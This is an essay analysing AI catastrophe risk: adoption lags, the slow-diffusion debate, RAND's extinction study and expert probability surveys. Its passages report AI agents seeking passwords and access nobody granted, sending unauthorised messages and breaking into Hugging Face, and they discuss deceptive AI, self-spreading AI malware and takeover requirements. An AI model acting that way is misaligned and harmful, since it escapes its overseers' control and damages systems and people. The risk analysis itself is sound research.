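Some harms depend on adoption. For example, AI can't send a country's ambulances to the wrong addresses until the ambulance services use it. Others depend on access to physical things, such as laboratories, factories and weapons. Attackers also need time to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground about two years after it began work on nerve gas. Meanwhile, defenders can delay or prevent the harm, for instance by repairing software or developing vaccines.

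These delays can overlap, and some can begin before the AI exists. If a group needs 18 months to equip a laboratory, and a model able to guide its work comes out a year after the group starts, the lag from the model's release is six months. A group that already has a laboratory could begin at once. The date of the first attack therefore depends on the best-prepared attacker, whose lag may be much shorter than average.

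Physical access could also become quicker. RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". If warehouses and homes were already full of robots when such an AI appeared, it would need to hijack them but would not have to wait for someone to build them.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the defenders' side with a simple formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

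C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them, and G is the gap between the two. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. The formula still shows why a long lag isn't automatically safe. If control improves more slowly than AI does, people are worse placed to control AI at the end of the lag than at the beginning.

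### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that people and organisations would still be slow to put the technology to use, even if research sped up enormously. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity clearly raised productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

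The need for reliability slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, took hours to surpass the best human players. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because their mistakes can kill people while they are learning, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time. In medicine, a tool from the software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis well in the company's own tests, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

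Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Prospect gives another example of slow change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic, which now uses more than 250 AI models, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%.

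According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the same caution protects people from catastrophic accidents. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with a factory. This is a good argument that machines that are clumsy or take instructions too literally won't cause disasters, but it is weaker for a system that behaves well until it has power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it with the help of other AI. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument has little bearing on the risk of nuclear war.

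Narayanan and Kapoor's position has become more explicitly conditional since 2025. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, though he isn't very worried about recursive self-improvement. An essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The two have also sought agreement with the *AI 2027* forecasters. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) accept that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems by itself.

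### Attackers don't have to wait

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly every part of this position, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. *Lab vs. Life* identifies one reason for the disagreement. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on experience with real users. If a laboratory can make most of the progress by itself, slow adoption by customers won't hold that progress back.

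In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They explain that their argument about slow diffusion was about jobs. Their argument about misuse rests on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

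The evidence on ordinary adoption broadly supports them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI is much more dangerous than they do, but in spring 2026 he still agreed with them about jobs because economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

Software attacks have followed capability much more quickly. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025 and in September detected the Chinese espionage campaign that used it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents resumed sending unauthorised messages and broke into Hugging Face within a week, with no attacker directing them.

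| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From Edison's first central power station to clear gains in productivity | Nearly 40 years |
| Development of self-driving cars | Over 20 years |
| From the first mass-market generative AI product to use by 40% of American adults | Under 2 years |
| From general release of Claude Code to detection of an espionage campaign that used it | About 4 months |
| From renewed messages among OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Under a week |

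The table shows that figures for business adoption are a poor guide to how soon misuse will begin. It compares unlike things, though, since breaking into a network is much easier than rebuilding an industry. It also doesn't show that catastrophe would quickly follow capability, because neither attack killed anyone or did lasting damage on a large scale.

Slow adoption can even help attackers, because defences only work once defenders adopt them. On 14 April 2017, hackers leaked a tool that the US National Security Agency had built for breaking into Windows computers. Four weeks later, a worm called WannaCry used it to spread around the world. Microsoft had published a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and the worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. If AI finds flaws faster while hospitals take just as long to install fixes, the slowness that protects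 people from bad medical software will also expose them to attacks.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders have coped with this kind of change before. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years, and have become mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. They admit that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could take down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. They estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restricting access to a dangerous model delays wider access by months at most.

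Future attacks might not need a human attacker to keep them going. In his newsletter, Clark describes a research prototype of a computer virus that uses AI to choose how to spread and runs that AI on the machines it infects. It was a laboratory demonstration, and some of the infected machines must be powerful enough to run a model. But if something like it escaped, it could keep spreading without a budget, a customer or an account that a developer could close.

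In biology the lag should be longer, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Extinction would probably take the longest to follow capability, because it requires control over far more of the physical world than a cyberattack does. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

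Vermeer and colleagues examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer doubts that even launching all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would cause extinction. People are too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

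Disease is a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill 99.99994%. The RAND researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, but AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction or rule it out.

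Extreme heating came closest to disproving their hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Making 300 million tonnes in five years would require 60 million tonnes a year, about a third of world ammonia production by weight. Hiding an industry of that size would be extremely difficult, and the report says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in building one.

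The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it.

Doing without human workers may be the hardest requirement. An AI that killed the workers at its power station would soon lose its electricity unless it had robots that could run the station, repair the cables and eventually replace the computers. The need for persuasion may be easier to meet, though Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI succeeded at raising money for charity, but this weakens the prediction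 only slightly because people often give small sums willingly.

Vermeer thinks it would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction, because it would need all four things at once and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He doesn't rule it out, because someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The methods could also be combined. For example, a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

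*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objects that a superintelligent AI would not be limited to three methods that a human team thought of. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, without needing to hurry.

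This is a fair criticism of using RAND's study to estimate existential risk, because permanent disempowerment doesn't require reaching the last survivors. An AI already in control would also have less need to hide a chemical industry. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had invaded their country and threatened to bomb more cities, and an AI would need some comparable force. The occupation ended after five years largely because of outside armies, and a conquered world would have none. RAND's results are good evidence that rapid extinction is very difficult, but weak evidence about how long it would take AI to gain lasting control.

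### How much the lag changes the answer

An invented example shows how the lag affects the probability of catastrophe by 2036. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 30% chance of arriving early in the decade, a 30% chance of arriving in the middle, and a 40% chance of arriving too late to matter. A forecaster who expects a short lag might think there is an 80% chance that harm could follow in time if the capability arrives early, and a 40% chance if it arrives in the middle. If harm that follows in time has a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, the total is

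(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40) × 0.10 = 3.6%.

Another forecaster agrees about everything except the lag, and puts the chances of harm following in time at 20% and 5%. The total is then

(0.30 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.05) × 0.10 = 0.75%.

The lag alone changes the total almost fivefold. Changing the arrival dates has a smaller effect in this example. If the first forecaster gave a 70% chance that the capability would arrive early and a 30% chance that it would arrive in the middle, the total would less than double, from 3.6% to 6.8%.

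The 10% might change too. If a longer lag gave defenders time to halve it, the second forecaster's total would fall to about 0.4%. But delay could also make an eventual attack worse, because by then the attacker might have a better model and more hospitals and power companies might depend on AI. The lag also differs between cyberattacks, pandemics and robot armies, so it is better to calculate the risk of each separately than to use one average lag.

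### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Many people expect smaller disasters to warn the world before a catastrophe. Suppose both occur at random, with small disasters happening once every two years on average and catastrophes once every 20. The chance that a small disaster comes first is about 91%. The warning is useful only if people finish responding in time. If an effective response takes one year, the chance of getting a warning and completing the response before a catastrophe is about 86%. If it takes five years, the chance falls to about 71%.

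The calculation assumes that small and large disasters happen independently. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would break this assumption, because it would avoid causing small disasters that might expose it. Terrorists are less able to avoid small disasters, since most attempts at a large attack fail or do less harm than intended.

Warnings also work better when people can see what caused the harm. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. The cause would be easier to establish for a break-in by AI agents, which leaves records that investigators can read, than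 for a gradual loss of jobs or trust, which has many possible causes.

The training pauses of 2026 are the best test so far of whether AI companies will slow down before a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks and later shelved a model, and Anthropic postponed a large training run. This is evidence that companies under intense competitive pressure will give up some time and money even when there have been no mass deaths.

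But the attack was an unusually easy warning to act on because it was sudden, embarrassed a leading developer and had a clear cause. OpenAI had failed to act on less obvious signs in May and early July. The pauses were voluntary, so each company decided when its own would end, and no rival had to stop. They gave the companies time to add safeguards but did not solve the problem that had caused them, and in November OpenAI was still disclosing new misbehaviour by its agents.

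The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether evidence of a danger is likely to arrive before the danger becomes irreversible, and whether researchers could get that evidence sooner. Some preparation can begin before the evidence arrives. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for establishing emergency protocols before a serious loss of control occurs. A response that would take five years to design after a disaster might take only months if officials had already agreed who could disconnect which systems.

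Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends heavily on society using its time well, but they are not confident that the American government will. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the government's investment in resilience as underwhelming. As of May 2026, they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

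## Probability estimates for the coming years and why they differ

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%. They differ partly because researchers asked different kinds of people different questions. The rest of the gap is real disagreement, which months of argument have barely reduced.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The highest figures come from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The panel answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk, they estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by September 2030 in two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. With "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the averages for the five risks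 with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries race one another and release unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. Even with mitigations, they gave all 24 more than a 5% chance.

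The intervals show only how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If a thousand experts shared the same mistaken belief, the interval would be very narrow, but the average would still be wrong.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They also did not ask the experts for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens, and nobody can calculate it from the separate figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the same few events accounted for nearly all the risks, the chance could be only slightly above 21.5%, the highest single figure. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could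 count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

### Forecasters and machine learning researchers

The lowest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which counted AI as the cause of a catastrophe only if it helped kill at least 10% of humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite median estimates of 0.01% from superforecasters and 0.35% from AI specialists for such a catastrophe by 2030.

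The institute then brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical for eight weeks in April and May 2023, to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute published the results in 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed version.

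Their definition of existential catastrophe covers only extinction and a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. These figures therefore leave out most forms of permanent disempowerment, such as AI taking power from a human population that remains large and prosperous.

The largest survey, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was usually 5%.

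| Source | Question and threshold | Window | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | The 120 of 272 AI risk experts who claimed expertise in this risk | Mean 21.5% |
| Karger and colleagues | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2022 to 2030 | Superforecasters and AI specialists | Medians 0.01% and 0.35% |
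| Rosenberg and Karger | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2023 to 2100 | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants | Medians 0.12% and 20% |
| AI Impacts | The long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad", for example extinction | No limit | AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | About a quarter of the same researchers | Median 5% |

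### Converting one window into another

If the risk is the same every year, a yearly probability p becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years. A 10% chance over five years corresponds to about 2.1% a year. Over ten years it becomes 1 − 0.9² = 19%, slightly less than double, because doubling would count cases with a catastrophe in both five-year periods twice. By the same calculation, the panel's five-year estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would be about 38% over ten years.

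Yearly estimates can also be compared with safety limits. A risk of 2.1% a year is about a hundred times the one-in-5,000 limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed for accidents killing 50 or more people. The comparison is loose because that limit was for a single industrial site. Still, the gap is wide enough to support the view in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi project's website, that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

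The conversion fails if the yearly risk changes. For example, if the chance is 10% over the first five years and the yearly risk then doubles to about 4.2% because AI becomes more capable, the ten-year chance is 27%. If better safeguards instead halve the yearly risk, the ten-year chance is about 15%.

Specialists in the 2022 tournament expected the risk to rise. They gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, which would mean only about 1.2% by 2050 if the yearly risk stayed constant. Their median for 2050 was 5%, a figure that Willis and colleagues also cite. Reaching 5% would require a yearly risk after 2030 about six times as high as before.

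Converting an estimate for the period up to 2100 into one for a single decade is even less reliable. If the concerned participants' 20% were spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, about 3% would fall within any ten of them. But two people who both give 20% by 2100 could expect the danger at very different times. Someone who expects AI to surpass people by 2030 might place most of it in the following few years, while someone who expects this in 2070 would place almost none of it before 2036.

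Estimates also go out of date as the period they cover passes. After one year without a catastrophe, an expert who believed in a constant risk adding up to 21.5% over five years should put the chance for the remaining four at about 18%, only because less time is left. The panel finished answering in November 2025, before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before METR found that the pace of model improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so its members might well give higher figures now.

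### Thresholds, averages and wording

The panel's threshold of a million deaths is about 800 times lower than the tournament's, so its probabilities should be much higher. The size of the gap depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. Suppose a disaster with ten times as many deaths is a third as likely, which is roughly the pattern for wars. A disaster that kills 800 million people would then be about 24 times less likely than one that kills a million, and the panel's 21.5% would fall to about 0.9%. That is less than three times the tournament specialists' 0.35%, but about 90 times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

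Some of the 21.5% presumably reflects financial losses rather than deaths, so the gap between the two groups of specialists may be smaller than it looks from the headline figures. The superforecasters seem to have disagreed with both groups.

The type of average also matters, because a few very worried people can raise the mean without affecting the median. If eight people in a group of ten say 2% and the other two say 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 17.6%. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the usual figures from the other sources are medians. In the AI Impacts survey, answers to the questions about extinction or severe disempowerment had medians of 5% to 10% but means of 14% to 19%. IFLScience mistakenly reported the 5% as the mean, which made the researchers' average estimate look much lower than it was.

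Neither average is always better. The median describes the typical respondent fairly well, but it would be the same if the two worried people had said 3%. The mean reflects how worried they are, which makes sense if they may know something the others don't, but it also gives them a lot of influence even if they are wrong.

Small changes in a question's wording can change the estimates people give. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the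 median, a difference between 5% and 10% in two separate surveys means very little.

The Delphi scenarios may have a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid suggesting a particular level of spending. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, which could range from better testing by developers to an international treaty.

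### Who agrees to take part

People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours answering questions about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts by email or through other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. If the invited experts who responded gave an average of 21.5%, and the rest would have said 10%, the average for everyone invited would be about 12%. Nobody knows what those who didn't respond would have said, but Saeri and colleagues think experts who volunteer may be more concerned than their peers.

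The panel's rule that experts rate only the risks they know about may have added to this effect. Someone who has spent ten years studying AI-assisted weapons knows more than most people about what could go wrong, and probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous. Most of the panel also came from North America and Europe, and only nine members worked at leading AI companies.

AI Impacts tried harder to avoid recruiting mainly people worried about AI. According to its *FAQ*, it wrote to every author it could contact from the chosen venues, paid participants, sent many reminders and obscured the topic in its invitation. Most of those invited still didn't respond. The survey is better evidence of what AI researchers in general think, but many of them have never studied how an AI catastrophe might happen, and technical skill in AI doesn't make someone good at predicting events such as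 wars or pandemics.

The study of concerned and sceptical forecasters recruited its two groups because they disagreed, rather than for being typical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants came by referral from the wider effective altruism movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The estimates of 20% and 0.12% therefore show how far apart informed people can be, and averaging them would not give the view of informed people in general.

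### Beliefs that argument hardly moved

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did little to reduce disagreement between specialists and superforecasters, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. This suggests that the two groups did not disagree only because they knew different facts.

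The later study tested several explanations for this. Participants had enough time, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They could also summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than because a sceptic had persuaded them.

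Both groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. A test result can't settle which group has the better starting point. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that arguments with many steps usually fail somewhere. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for other species.

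The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a fall of more than half in the population, or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many of the sceptics therefore think AI could go badly wrong, but they expect it to take much longer and doubt that it would kill everyone.

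Track records are of limited help in deciding whose forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust both groups' forecasts of AI progress, and the superforecasters' slightly more. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts of catastrophe, because people could underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that societies are hard to destroy.

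### Why RAND gave no probability for AI

In their 2024 assessment of six hazards, Willis and colleagues estimated likelihood only "where feasible", and they did not think it was feasible for AI. They give two main reasons. First, AI is entirely new and has no record of catastrophes, so they would have low confidence in a probability from any source, including a survey of experts. Second, probabilities would make very different hazards look comparable, even though an asteroid estimate rests on astronomical observations and a geological record, while an AI estimate rests mostly on opinion.

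Instead, they described how each hazard could lead to disaster, what the consequences would be and what people could do about it. This separates the well-understood parts of a causal chain from the poorly understood ones. A planner preparing for an AI-assisted pandemic could then identify laboratory supplies as a place to intervene, which they could not do from a figure of 21%.

Willis and colleagues assessed the risk of an AI takeover and found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". They called the likelihood over a century unknowable. Their finding is compatible with a substantial risk, especially for something unprecedented, and they warn elsewhere in the assessment that low confidence is not the same as low probability. They cite only an article about AI consciousness and a paper questioning whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly.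 This is weak support, because AI could take power without being conscious and could become dangerous gradually.

The takeover scenarios they considered assume, among other things, that AI could improve itself and that it could draw resources away from people to achieve its own goals. In 2024 they described such scenarios as thought exercises without an empirical basis. These two premises now have an empirical basis. METR found in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, and in July OpenAI's agents had sought out passwords and access that nobody had told them to take.

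No one has tested the final step, in which people are unable to resist, because no AI system is yet far more capable than people at everything that matters for holding power. Willis and colleagues also asked what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. RAND partly answered this in its 2025 study of extinction, finding the requirements very demanding. The verdict is therefore still reasonable about whether a takeover could succeed, though it is out of date about how one might begin.

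RAND has since surveyed 24 American experts, also by the Delphi method, on which legal and policy measures would best reduce the probability of AI catastrophes, including loss of human control (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). Experts can give useful answers about which measures would lower a risk most, even if nobody knows how large the risk is.

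### Whether to use the numbers

The best argument for giving probabilities is that words are more ambiguous. "No compelling evidence" could mean 0.1% to one reader and 10% to another, and neither would discover the misunderstanding. People who refuse to give numbers also still judge likelihood. Willis and colleagues call one route to nuclear war the "least likely", and say that the chance of people causing a global environmental catastrophe, with or without AI, "seems high". In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger defends published estimates as a reference point. People who disagree can say by how much and explain what they think the forecasters missed.

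The best argument against giving a single probability is that it conceals how much evidence lies behind it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (p(doom) is slang for someone's probability of an AI disaster) proposes rating the evidence that a risk will occur separately from the evidence that it won't. The two ratings need not add up to 100%. Suppose one analyst rates the evidence for a catastrophe at 10% and the evidence against it at 90%, while another rates them at 10% and 40% because half of the question is unresolved. Both might say 10% if they had to give one number, but the first analyst has a firm estimate, while the second has a range from 10% to 60% and would learn much more from further research.

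Comparisons within one study are generally more trustworthy than the absolute figures. The same experts estimated the risk from dangerous capabilities with and without mitigations, so any tendency to overestimate or underestimate the risk probably affected both answers. Their belief that sensible measures could cut the risk by almost half is therefore more informative than the 21.5% figure, although it is still only a belief. They were not asked which measures would achieve this.

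For many decisions a rough number is enough. One sceptic in the 2023 study remarked that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A government can make this reasoning explicit by calculating how likely a catastrophe must be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose an emergency plan costs $100 million and would halve the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe. It would save $50 billion if the catastrophe happened, so it is worth funding if the chance is above 0.2%. An equally effective plan that costs $10 billion is worth funding only if the chance is above 20%. A government could fund the first plan without deciding which experts to believe. The Delphi panel's average would only just justify the second, and a slightly more sceptical panel's average would not.
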